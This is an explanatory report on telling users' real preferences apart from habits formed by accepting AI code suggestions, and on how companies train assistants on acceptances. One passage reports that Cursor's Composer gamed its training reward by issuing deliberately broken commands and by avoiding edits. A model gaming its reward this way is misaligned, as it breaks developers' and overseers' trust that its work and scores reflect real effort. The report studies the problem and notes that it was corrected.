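# Telling users' own preferences apart from habits taught by an assistant's suggestions

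## What an accepted suggestion records

Many programs now make suggestions to people while they work or browse, such as the next line of code, the rest of a sentence, a film, or a ranked page of search results. The company behind the program usually logs each suggestion and what the user did next. An acceptance is any logged action that takes up a suggestion, such as pressing Tab to insert a proposed line of code. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. Companies use this rate to judge whether a system suits its users, and some also train the system on the acceptances. Both uses treat an acceptance as evidence of what the user wants. But people who use a system for months also adapt to it, so their later acceptances may partly result from their earlier use of the system.

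Suppose a Python developer, on her first day with a code assistant, presses Tab to accept a suggestion that builds a list in one dense line, where she might have written a four-line loop. Six months later she accepts the same sort of line, and the two log entries look alike. The assistant had not taught her anything before the first suggestion, so she must have accepted it for reasons she already had, such as her taste, being in a hurry, or perhaps what colleagues had told her about the assistant. She could have accepted the later one for the same reasons. But she could also have stopped reading the suggestions, come to like dense lines after reading several hundred of them, or found that the assistant gets them right.

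### What the log holds and what it lacks

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes logs of this kind kept by JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. For each suggestion, the editor stores several hundred features. It collects 120 at the start, including the user's current typing speed, and the rest describe the surrounding context, the run of the model and the suggestion itself. The raw code around the cursor is more sensitive, and the company collected it only from internal users working in Kotlin. Each suggestion is labelled positive if the user presses Tab, and negative if she presses Escape or keeps typing.

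That label records only the keypress, so a line that she deletes a minute later counts the same as one that stays in the program for years. A more useful log would also record later edits to the inserted text and the time between the suggestion's appearance and the Tab, since someone who accepts four lines within a fifth of a second has hardly read them. These measures still wouldn't settle what she preferred, because a heavy edit may mean that she regretted accepting the suggestion or that she only wanted a starting point. Earlier research that de Moor and colleagues cite found that developers often accept a snippet and put off checking it, in which case pressing Tab means something closer to "I'll look at this later" than to "this is right".

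The log also covers only the suggestions that users were shown. At JetBrains, users were shown 31% of the suggestions the model generated and accepted 31% of those, or roughly one in ten of all suggestions generated. When the company added a filter to hide suggestions that a user would probably reject, acceptance rates rose by a relative 33% to 48% in tests with 157 to 278 users for each of three programming languages. A filter can raise the acceptance rate without changing users' preferences or improving the model that writes the code, because it reduces the number of suggestions shown. Users also respond to filtering. Another classifier blocked about 20% of requests before the model wrote anything, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, and de Moor and colleagues attributed the difference to users changing how they interacted with the editor.

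However many features it has, a log of this sort omits the code the developer would have written unaided and her reasons for accepting the suggestion. Nobody can observe the unaided code once the suggestion is on her screen, and her later edits do not recover it, because she starts from the suggestion rather than a blank line. A researcher could ask for her reasons, but Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can sway the answer.

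### Five sources of an acceptance

Her acceptance may express a prior preference, which is what she would have chosen before using the assistant. Perhaps she wrote dense one-line lists in her last job. Such preferences matter a good deal in practice. When the JetBrains researchers reviewed their classifiers' errors, they found that selections and rejections were "often a matter of personal preference".

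An accepted suggestion may instead express an induced preference, a taste the developer now holds because of her exposure to the assistant's suggestions. Economists have traditionally inferred preferences from choices, assuming that the preference came first. Franklin and colleagues argue that preferences and behaviour influence each other, and that behaviour often comes before the preference it produces. A developer with an induced preference for dense lines would keep writing them even without the assistant. A later section considers whether that history makes the taste any less hers.

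A learned expectation is a belief, formed through use, about how good the assistant's suggestions are likely to be. Her taste in code may not have changed at all. Such a belief can be accurate. If she has checked two hundred dense lines and found three errors, she has learned something true about the assistant, and accepting the next one with a quick glance is sensible. The same belief would be less well founded if she had formed it from a handful of easy cases, and it would go out of date if the company replaced the model with a worse one.

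Accepting suggestions is a habit when past acceptances have strengthened the tendency to accept and it no longer depends on judging each suggestion. Franklin and colleagues class habits, desires and emotional reactions as automatic motivation, and conscious beliefs and attitudes as reflective motivation. Habit differs from expectation in how it responds to errors. If the user notices that the assistant has started making errors, her expectation drops at once, whereas a habit may carry on for some time. The distinction is not sharp, because a person with a well-founded expectation has good reason to check less, and checking less for long enough is presumably one way a habit starts.

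The last source is saved effort. The developer accepts a suggestion because it is good enough and rewriting it would take more effort than the improvement is worth. Suppose she values the suggested line at *s* and her own loop at *o*, and typing the loop takes effort *c*. She accepts whenever *s* > *o* − *c*, so her acceptance shows only that she prefers her own version by less than *c*, if she prefers it at all. The other sources fit into the same inequality. Prior preference sets the initial values of *s* and *o*, and induced preference shifts them. A learned expectation replaces *s* with her estimate of *s* when she has not read the line closely, and habit means that she skips the comparison. Franklin and colleagues treat ease as one influence on preference, citing research in which people on average preferred activities that were easier for them. Saved effort is still worth distinguishing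 from preference because, in principle, a test could make both versions available with one keystroke and record which she picks.

### Past choices and lasting differences

Economists studying unemployment faced a version of this problem long before code assistants existed. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, set out two explanations. The first is state dependence, the effect of past choices or events on later ones. Being out of work may itself change a person's later prospects, so that an otherwise identical person who had kept a job would fare differently. The second is heterogeneity, meaning that people may differ in lasting ways that the data do not measure, and those who were prone to unemployment before remain prone to it. If an analyst does not allow for heterogeneity, it produces what Heckman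 calls "spurious" state dependence. The distinction mattered for policy because a short-term employment programme lowers unemployment for years afterwards if unemployment does lasting damage, but its benefit ends with the programme if people simply differ.

Differences between users can easily be mistaken for an effect of their past choices. Suppose two developers see equal numbers of suggestions, and one has a 60% chance of accepting each suggestion while the other has a 20% chance, whatever they did before. In their pooled logs, they accept 50% of the suggestions that follow an acceptance but only 33% of those that follow a rejection. Accepting one suggestion would therefore appear to make them more likely to accept the next, even though it has no effect.

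Heckman, who also makes the point with urns of coloured balls, writes the problem as a regression, which carries over directly to acceptances. Let *d*(*i*,*t*) be 1 if developer *i* accepts her *t*-th suggestion and 0 if she does not. Then

*d*(*i*,*t*) = φ(*i*) + δ × (number of *i*'s earlier acceptances) + *U*(*i*,*t*)

where φ(*i*) is her personal baseline, δ is the effect of each past acceptance and *U* is chance. If the analyst gives everyone the same average baseline, people with high baselines also turn out to have long records of acceptance, and the estimate of δ comes out too high. The remedy is a separate baseline for each person, which requires a long enough record of the same people over time. A single snapshot of many people will not do. In his own data, on the employment of married women, Heckman found that past work still raised the chance of current work among women past their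 childbearing years after he had allowed for such differences. For younger women the effect was weak. Cruder methods overstated it dramatically.

He also found that the unmeasured differences faded over time, so even the assumption of a fixed personal baseline can fail. A developer who moves to a project with different style rules may change which suggestions she accepts for months, even though her earlier acceptances didn't cause the change.

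Even a correct δ would not distinguish between induced preference, learned expectation and habit. All three are forms of state dependence, since earlier use changes later choices. Prior preference belongs to heterogeneity. Saved effort could belong to either category. Typing may always have been a chore for her, or she may be out of practice at writing loops because the assistant writes them.

### When the data fit only one explanation

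An explanation is identified when the data, together with stated assumptions, fit it and none of its rivals. More data of the same kind does not always make this possible. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) prove in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs* that, without further assumptions, a record of brand choices is always compatible with the claim that past purchases have no effect and shoppers only differ in taste.

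Kong and colleagues give an example with two shoppers, each representing half of a population. One buys brand A three times, and the other buys A once and then B twice. From these purchases alone, the share of shoppers whose choice depended on their previous one, averaged over the second and third purchases, could be anywhere from zero to three quarters. Price data can narrow this range. Suppose B was relatively expensive for the first shopper and relatively cheap for the second at the second purchase, then cheap for both at the third. If old prices affect today's choice only through what the shopper bought at those prices, the two halves of the population must have the same mix of dispositions at the third purchase, when they face the same prices. One half stays with A after buying A and the other stays with B after buying B, and the only disposition that fits both is to repeat the last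 purchase. Under that assumption, the estimated share for the third purchase narrows from anywhere between none and all to all. Using real purchase records across several categories of consumer goods, Kong and colleagues could conclude only that loyalty to the previous purchase accounted for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices.

An observer also cannot generally infer from behaviour both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it without further assumptions about what counts as rational (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018, as reported by Franklin and colleagues). If the developer accepts a clumsy line, she may like clumsy lines and have judged well, or she may dislike them and have accepted this one without reading it carefully.

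### What a study of brand inertia managed to separate

*State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) is the best-known attempt to separate tastes from habits in shopping. Households tend to buy the brand they bought last time. The model gave each household its own tastes, drawn from a flexible distribution, and added a term for the last brand bought. Studies of this type typically use temporary discounts to test whether households that switch brands for a discount stay away from their usual brand when prices return to normal. The tendency to repeat the last purchase remained after the model accounted for differing tastes, and it was not the result of temporary preferences that lasted several shopping trips.

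Dubé and his co-authors then compared three explanations for why past choices mattered. Buying a brand may change the buyer's preferences and make her loyal, searching for alternatives may take effort, or she may have learned how good the brand is. The data fitted loyalty but not search or learning. In this report's terms, search is close to saved effort, learning is learned expectation, and loyalty covers both induced preference and habit, which the study does not separate. Learning can be ruled out in such markets partly because its effect should change with experience. A household learns a lot from its first carton of a margarine and almost nothing from its fiftieth, so an influence of past choices that stays constant is unlikely to be learning. Kong and colleagues use a similar assumption. It suits old, familiar products but fits a developer's first six months with an assistant poorly,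 because she has the most to learn then and the company may change the model during that time.

In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), who include all three authors from the 2010 study, estimate that the earlier work understated loyalty by more than half. They observe that shopping records nearly always begin in the middle of a household's history, so the first recorded purchase already reflects both tastes and earlier loyalties. Treating the starting point as unrelated to taste inflates the estimate of loyalty, while assuming no loyalty at the start deflates it. A coding log has the same problem if it begins when a developer installs an assistant after two years of using a rival product.

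Levine and Seiler (2022) raise a more fundamental objection in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*. They studied bottled water purchases in American counties preparing for a hurricane, where a rush of demand probably emptied the shelves and pushed households onto brands they did not normally buy. In nearly 16,000 cases from fourteen hurricanes, households returned immediately to their earlier pattern afterwards, as they would if past choices had no effect. When Levine and Seiler fitted the usual price-based model to other households buying the same product, they estimated a positive effect far outside the range consistent with the hurricane data. They suspect that discounts coincide with advertising or better shelf space that outlasts the discount, so that old prices influence today's choice in a way the model does not include.

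This is a serious problem for the method, but less so for the idea that exposure changes people. Most of the affected households missed their usual brand of water on only one shopping trip. Levine and Seiler mention research by Figueroa and colleagues (2021) on an earthquake in Chile that kept two leading beers off the shelves for several weeks. Those beers had lower market shares when they returned. Six months of daily suggestions seem more like the weeks without those beers than a single shopping trip without the usual water.

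### Two questions

The following cases all concern whether anyone can separate the five sources using the available records, and whether a model trained on acceptances needs them separated.

A company that runs an assistant is better placed to separate preferences from habits than a researcher who studies supermarkets. Levine and Seiler describe the ideal experiment as one that makes a randomly chosen group of customers switch, which supermarket researchers can't easily arrange. The company can use a holdout, in which it withholds suggestions from randomly chosen users or at randomly chosen moments and compares the results. Withholding suggestions from the developer after six months shows how she writes now, with whatever tastes the assistant has given her. To find out how she would have written without the assistant, the company needs similar users who never had the suggestions.

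Whether a model needs to separate preference from habit depends on what it is for. A record of a user's acceptances may be enough to predict whether she will press Tab tomorrow with the same assistant, whatever her reasons for accepting. The distinction matters when a model is trained to increase acceptances, as when a company builds rewards from them. Training on acceptances that come from her prior preferences moves the assistant towards code she likes, but training on acceptances that come from habit rewards lines she has stopped reading, including the wrong ones.

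## Training Cursor Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions

The makers of the code editor Cursor train one of their models, Cursor Tab, directly on what users accept, and they describe the method in a post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025). The model predicts a developer's next action each time she types a character or moves her cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and she can accept it by pressing Tab. The post reports that Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

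Cursor wanted a high acceptance rate because wrong suggestions distract people from their work. A more capable model would only partly achieve this, since sometimes nobody could guess what a developer is about to type. At those moments, Cursor wanted the model to suggest nothing.

### From a keypress to a new model

Cursor used reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a model tries out actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Suppose the company wants the model to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In the example that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

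0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above 25%. One acceptance pays for three rejections. The same recipe works for any other threshold *t*, with a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. The reward that Cursor really uses is more complicated. It also takes account of the suggestion's size and of the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

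A method called the policy gradient turns these rewards into changes to the model:

∇*J*(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) · *R*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here θ is the model's adjustable weights, *s* is the state of the user's code, and *a* is what the model did, which may be to show nothing. π is the probability that the model would do *a* in state *s*, *R* is the reward, and *J* is the average reward. ∇ log π is the change in weights that would make *a* more likely. Because it is multiplied by the reward, each acceptance moves the weights towards making that suggestion again in similar code, and each rejection moves them away. Averaged over many keypresses, these moves point in the direction that raises the average reward.

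The formula is valid only for suggestions made by the version of the model being updated. After every update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version, called a checkpoint, and wait for users to respond to it. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 rounds a day. According to Jain, most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, and release a new model every few months.

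The formula also assumes that the model has no influence on which states of code occur, and that a given suggestion in a given state gets the same reward whatever the user saw last month. Both assumptions are reasonable over two hours but not over six months, because a developer's files fill up with lines she accepted earlier and she may respond differently to the same line. The simplified reward gives the model no credit for teaching her a habit that raises its reward later, so the training does not optimize for creating habits. But each round trains on users' current behavior, which includes any effects of earlier rounds.

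### What the published result measures

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor made the new model the default. These are the company's own figures, and they measure acceptance, which Cursor trained the model to raise. They are good evidence that the method works as designed, but they don't measure whether developers wrote better code or finished sooner.

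If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions changed by a factor of 0.79 × 1.28, or 1.01, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the acceptance rate rose almost entirely because fewer rejected suggestions appeared. With an old acceptance rate of 25%, for example, every 100 suggestions would have brought 25 acceptances and 75 rejections. For the same requests, the new model would make 79 suggestions, with 25 acceptances and 54 rejections. That helps users who are interrupted by unwanted suggestions, but, as with the JetBrains filter, it doesn't show that users found more suggestions they liked.

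GitHub, which makes the rival assistant Copilot, has published similar figures for a feature that predicts a developer's next edit. It compared each release with the version then in use. In May, the new model showed suggestions 18.8% less often, and users accepted them at a 23.2% higher rate. In November, the new model showed suggestions 24.5% less often, and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. On the same assumptions, the number of accepted suggestions stayed level in May and fell by about 4% in November.

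### How a habit can cross the threshold

Suppose the Python developer from the previous section starts out accepting 15% of the assistant's dense one-line lists, based only on her own taste. Showing her one earns 0.15 × 0.75 − 0.85 × 0.25 = −0.10 on average, so training pushes the model to withhold them. Months later, she reads suggestions less closely because most have been fine, and she accepts 30% of the dense lines. Showing one now earns +0.05 on average, and the model begins to offer them. The model would earn the same from a colleague who has always liked dense lines and accepted 30% of them, or from someone who accepts 30% after checking two hundred and learning that they are usually right. The reward is the same for all three because it depends only on whether they accept each suggestion.

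She could get used to dense lines even if the model rarely showed them, because a habit of pressing Tab can form on good suggestions and carry over to weak ones. The policy gradient also requires the model to try less likely suggestions now and then, so she would still see some dense lines. The percentages here are invented. The next section discusses whether acceptance really changes with months of use.

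If seeing a style more often makes developers more likely to accept it, training on acceptance will tend to favour familiar styles over better ones that users do not know yet. Say there is a clearer way to write the list, which the developer would accept 20% of the time today and 40% of the time after a month of seeing it. Today it earns an average reward of −0.05, so training makes it rarer. The developer then doesn't see it often enough to get used to it, and Cursor collects less and less evidence about how people would respond to it. This can happen even with a user who reads every line, if unfamiliar code takes her some time to appreciate.

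Newcomers are affected too, because the model is trained on everyone's keypresses together. Suppose the code around the cursor gives no hint of whether the user is a newcomer who accepts 15% of dense lines or an adapted user who accepts 30%. If adapted users supply a share *q* of the data, average acceptance is 0.15 + 0.15*q*, which passes 25% once *q* exceeds two thirds. The model then shows dense lines to everyone, although each one shown to a newcomer still has an average reward of −0.10. Heavy users count for more because *q* is a share of the data. If an adapted user sees four times as many suggestions as a newcomer, adapted users supply two thirds of the data when they are only a third of the people. Including how long each person has used the editor in the model's input would separate the two groups, though it would not reveal why long-time users accept more.

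A score may also rise because the users have changed. In the example, acceptance of dense lines doubles even if the company never changes the model, and anyone comparing this year's rate with last year's would think the model had improved. Testing two models at the same time on randomly divided users removes most of this problem, since both groups have the same history. Jain does not describe how Cursor made its comparison. Even with a random split, the model that better fits users' existing habits will tend to win.

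A good reply to all this is that a developer who has adapted may be well served by what she now expects. She reads familiar forms faster, and if she trusts the assistant because it has been right, withholding a line she would accept to respect her taste of six months ago only makes her type more. Cursor Tab is supposed to predict her next action, which depends on her present habits and preferences. This reply seems right when her expectations are accurate, and perhaps also when she has acquired a taste she would stand by. It does not cover lines she accepts unread, because accepting them is poor evidence of what suits her even by her present standards. It also does not help the newcomer. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much of the rise from 15% to 30% consists of unread lines, which cannot be determined from the reward.

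### The Copilot filter and the last suggestion

An older way to raise the acceptance rate is to filter requests before they reach the model, without changing the model itself. GitHub Copilot had such a filter in 2022, as the programmer Parth Thakkar showed in *Copilot Internals* by reverse-engineering its editor extension. Before sending a request, the extension computed a score from eleven inputs, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, it sent no request. Jain and the other Cursor engineers guess that GitHub had trained the filter to predict acceptance. GitHub (2023) confirmed that Copilot used the user's response to the last suggestion, and reported 4.5% fewer unwanted suggestions as a result.

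The user's response to the last suggestion strongly affected the filter's score. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists the weights from the June 2022 version of the extension, and the weight on this input was 0.997. The filter used logistic regression, so if the extension recorded an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, an acceptance multiplied the odds by about 2.7 compared with a rejection. A spot in the code that scored 10% after a rejection would then score 23% after an acceptance, and the extension would request a suggestion that it would otherwise have skipped. The same would happen at any spot that scored between about 6% and 15% after a rejection.

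An acceptance can predict another acceptance without any habit. In the pooled logs of the two developers from the previous section, whose past choices had no effect on later ones, an acceptance doubles the odds of another only because it is evidence of which developer is typing. That is close to Copilot's factor of 2.7, although Copilot's weight also accounts for the other ten inputs. An acceptance may also be a sign that the developer is writing easy, repetitive code where the next suggestion will be good too, or she may be pressing Tab out of habit. The filter's single weight combines all of these effects.

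The mixture of preference and habit in the score may do little harm when the filter is only deciding whether to show the next suggestion, since a prediction can be accurate without explaining why a user accepts. But the score shouldn't be read as a measure of taste. The filter also reinforces the behavior it predicts. It shows more suggestions to a user who accepts from habit, which gives her more practice at accepting, and fewer to a user who rejects a few in a row, who then has fewer chances to change her mind.

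Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, built a fuller filter from the logs of 535 programmers at Microsoft, with each user's previous five actions among its inputs. On past data, it could hide a quarter of the suggestions, about 95% of which users had rejected. The researchers also tested how much the logs were missing. In an earlier study, 21 programmers had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared, choosing from twelve states. A model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time without these labels and 83.6% with them. This may exaggerate the difference, because the programmers could see what they had accepted when they chose the labels. Still, the difference is large, and it comes from information about the programmer's state of mind, which one would need to tell a considered acceptance from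 a habitual one.

Filters of this kind have remained in use. In July 2023, GitHub's post *Smarter, more efficient coding* announced one that drew on more of a developer's usage patterns and raised the acceptance rate by a relative 6%. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) proposes removing suggestions that users would probably reject, and studies 66,329 logged interactions from one company for that purpose.

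### Whether code that stays is better evidence

Companies have their own reasons to look beyond acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that a system rewarded for acceptance would offer short fragments, since the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion, then used its predictions to choose how much of the correct solution to suggest for 164 programming problems. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the top-scoring suggestion ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token (a word or part of one). As they point out, the logs may already have contained mostly short suggestions, so the reward may not be the only cause.

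GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company had the same problem. It first tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then came to think that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports a 20% increase in that figure alongside a 12% higher acceptance rate. Thakkar found that the 2022 Copilot extension already recorded something similar. It checked for each accepted suggestion after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 10 minutes, and counted it as still present if less than half of its words had changed.

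*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor also applies its method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a developer's instructions. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error and does not define how long an edit must last to count as persistent.

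Rewarding only code that stays excludes hasty acceptances but still counts habitual ones. If the developer presses Tab, looks at the line and deletes it a minute later, this reward treats the suggestion as a failure, whereas Cursor's example reward for Tab would have been 0.75. Suppose she accepts 30 of every 100 dense lines, of which 15 suit her taste, 4 are hasty and soon deleted, and 11 are accepted out of habit without being read. Rewarding only the lines that stay lowers the count from 30 to 26, which is still above the 25% threshold, so the model continues to show her dense lines, although it would stop if only the 15 that suit her taste were counted.

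Saved effort helps explain this. Once the line is in her file, replacing it means deleting it and typing her own version, so a line that was good enough to accept is good enough to keep unless she learns something new about it. Keeping the line therefore adds information beyond the acceptance only when somebody discovers something about it, for instance when a test fails, a colleague objects or she finally reads it. Code is better in this respect than most things people accept, because a bad error often shows up by itself, though clumsy style rarely does. The checks also have to be quick, because a fault that takes three weeks to appear comes too late for a reward used in a five-hour cycle.

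Dissatisfied messages have a similar weakness, because a developer who has come to expect clumsy edits may stop complaining about them. Cursor compared versions running side by side, so a general decline in complaints would not by itself produce the 3.13% difference, but it could still hide faults the versions share.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to earn rewards by cheating, because people who are trying to get work done notice. They give two examples from Composer's training. Cursor at first discarded cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model could avoid a penalty on a hard task by deliberately issuing a broken one. Later the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems, the second after monitoring showed the rate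 of edits falling. This is reassuring about failures that users or engineers can see. But when users have stopped reading a line, they don't complain about it and it stays in the file, so it counts as a success on both of Composer's measures.

Evidence on how often developers rewrite code they accepted is limited. de Moor and colleagues (2024) cite a report by the analytics firm GitClear that found a strong correlation between adopting AI completion and code churn, meaning code that developers change or remove soon after writing it. A correlation across projects does not show that developers rewrote the same lines they had accepted, and teams that adopt assistants early may differ from others in other ways. Copilot's timed checks tracked individual suggestions, but only for ten minutes.

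The same 2024 paper describes a different way to avoid relying on acceptance. Its filter was trained to treat every moment when a user requests a suggestion with a keyboard shortcut as a good moment to show one, even if she then rejects it. A habit of pressing Tab at whatever appears cannot produce such a request. However, the request indicates only when to show a suggestion, not which one she would like.

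### Other companies that train on acceptances

Cursor is no longer unusual in using such data, though it remains the clearest case of using acceptance itself as the reward. In March 2026 GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on data from users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The data include suggestions that users accepted or modified, but exclude anything from business and enterprise customers. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees for about a year, and cited higher acceptance rates in several languages as evidence that this worked. It did not specify in the announcement whether it treats an accepted suggestion as a reward or as an example to imitate. Modified suggestions ought to be more useful than those accepted unchanged, because the changes are the developer's own work and show that she read the line. Microsoft,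 which owns GitHub, also lists learning from accepted and modified suggestions in its training page *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow*.

GitHub's post on next-edit suggestions also describes plans for a feature that would offer suggestions more or less readily to each developer, depending on how often she accepts, dismisses or ignores them. This resembles the old Copilot filter but would use a longer history. It would have the same problem, because someone who accepts suggestions out of habit would receive more of them.

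JetBrains' *Better AI Depends on Better Data* (2025) announced that the company's editors would be able to collect edit histories, terminal use and interactions with AI features, partly to train its own models. Collection is on by default for people with free non-commercial licences, who can switch it off, while companies have to opt in. An edit history can show more than a record of keypresses, including what became of a line over days or weeks and what the same developer writes when no suggestion appears.

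The editor Zed keeps acceptance out of the training examples. According to Zed's *How We Developed Zeta2*, from April 2026, the company records where volunteers were in their code and what they had recently edited, then has a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predict the next edit. Zed's own model learns to reproduce those predictions, so a user's habit of pressing Tab doesn't directly affect any example. The habit still has an indirect effect, because Zed used the acceptance rate as its main guide when deciding whether to release the model to everyone. GitHub likewise trained its next-edit model on volunteers' editing sessions and a grading model's verdicts. It compared almost thirty candidates over a summer and used acceptance as one of the measures for choosing between the most promising. Choosing a model partly by acceptance is a weaker form of training on it. Zed may move closer to Cursor's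 method. In *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*, Zed reports tests of preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and tells users that every prediction they accept or dismiss helps to shape later models.

Academic work on code completion mostly takes a different approach. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends rewarding a completion for its closeness to reference code, the code a programmer wrote at that point. If she wrote it without an assistant, her habit of accepting suggestions cannot have influenced it. Code written without an assistant is getting harder to find among users of these products. According to GitHub, Copilot was already producing an average of 46% of its users' code by early 2023.

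## Why rising acceptance in coding logs has several explanations

A rise in acceptance over several months could have at least seven causes, so a company can't conclude from it alone that developers have come to like its assistant. The company may have improved the model. Developers may now write better prompts or give the assistant easier tasks. Those who disliked it may have left, so that the later figures describe only the people who stayed. The people who stayed may have learned to expect good suggestions, formed a habit of accepting them, or changed their taste in code. Several research groups have followed developers for months or years, but few recorded acceptance itself.

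### A rise from 4.7% to 38%

*Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the acceptance rate for DeputyDev, a coding assistant the company 1mg built for itself, rose from 4.7% in March 2025 to 38% in August. Over the same period, the number of developers using it grew from 10 to 250. The original ten made up at most 4% of users in August, so the March and August rates describe almost entirely different people.

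The tool also became faster. Developers found the first version too slow because it took two to three seconds to respond, and the company cut this to under half a second. Developers also shifted from chat mode, where they ask for code in a conversation and copy what they want, towards act mode, where the assistant proposes changes to their files and they accept or decline them. Copying fell from 21% in May to between 10% and 12%, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to this shift. A developer who now accepts a line she would once have copied raises the acceptance rate, even if she likes the code no better than before.

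The acceptance rate reached 35% to 38% and stayed there while usage grew enormously. Kumar and colleagues read this as a sign of stable code quality, but the rate could also have held steady if quality had slipped while developers checked less. The company didn't assign developers to the tool at random, and these figures can't rule out any of the seven explanations.

### Who remains in the data

Figures sorted by users' experience have a similar weakness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks permission before it acts, but users can accept its actions in advance by letting it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, which suggests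 that they have changed how they supervise it rather than simply stopped watching.

But someone who dislikes the agent is unlikely to reach a 750th session. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always approve everything automatically and 800 never do. If 500 of the 800 quit and everyone else stays, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behavior. The tasks and the product may also differ between early and late sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* attributes a related trend, the agent working unattended for longer, to users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a steadily improving product.

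In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed about 152 million events that JetBrains logged from 800 developers between October 2022 and October 2024. Half of the developers had used the company's AI Assistant at least once in every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it. Because the membership of each group is fixed, a trend cannot come from people joining or leaving. But the AI group includes nobody who tried the assistant and gave it up, so its trends may not hold for adopters in general.

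Among the AI users, characters typed rose by 587 a month, compared with 75 among the others, and deletions rose by 102 a month, compared with 7.6. The comparison with non-users makes it unlikely that a change affecting every developer, such as a redesign of the editor, caused the difference. But the researchers did not count acceptances, and they say they were looking for patterns of change, not trying to isolate causes. Their statistical model also fits one straight line through all 24 months for each group, so we can't tell from it whether a developer's behaviour began to change when she adopted the assistant or had been changing already.

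The same researchers surveyed 62 developers who had used AI tools but were not the ones in the logs. Of these, 61.3% said their reliance on the tools had grown since they adopted them, and 14.5% said it had fallen. Growing reliance could come from a learned expectation, a habit, a change of taste or a better model, and respondents may not know which.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of the 158 eligible engineers in the first round, 95 could be matched with answers in the second. Anyone who had stopped using assistants by then was ineligible, so the matched group excludes people who gave up on them during those six months. Those who remained reported a modest shift from creating code towards verifying it. If that is accurate, it counts against the idea that people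 stop checking. I would be cautious about relying on it, though, because developers can misjudge their own routines. Half of the developers in the JetBrains survey saw no change in how often they edited their code, while deletions in the logs of AI users were rising every month.

### Earlier use as a predictor of later use

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* addresses the question more directly, using logs of every acceptance and rejection by 113 developers over six months. The share of suggestions a developer had accepted in the previous seven days was one of the two strongest predictors of whether they would accept the next one. The paper interprets this as a positive feedback loop, in which satisfaction leads to more use and more trust. But the analysis pools all the developers without a separate baseline for each, and lasting differences between them would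 produce the same correlation, as in the first section's example of two developers. The number of suggestions a developer had received in the past week made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against an exposure effect, because habits may take months to form.

Microsoft's engineers had used GitHub Copilot in their editors for several years when the company offered them Copilot CLI, an agent that works from the command line. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, counted the days on which each engineer had used Copilot in the editor during the 13 weeks before the rollout. Engineers with 1 to 14 such days had 49% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than engineers with none, and those with more than 60 days had 83% higher odds. (Odds 83% higher would turn a 10% chance into about 17%.) But among engineers who tried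 Copilot CLI, those who had used Copilot in the editor had 12% to 15% lower odds of keeping it, where keeping it meant using it on at least five of the first 14 days.

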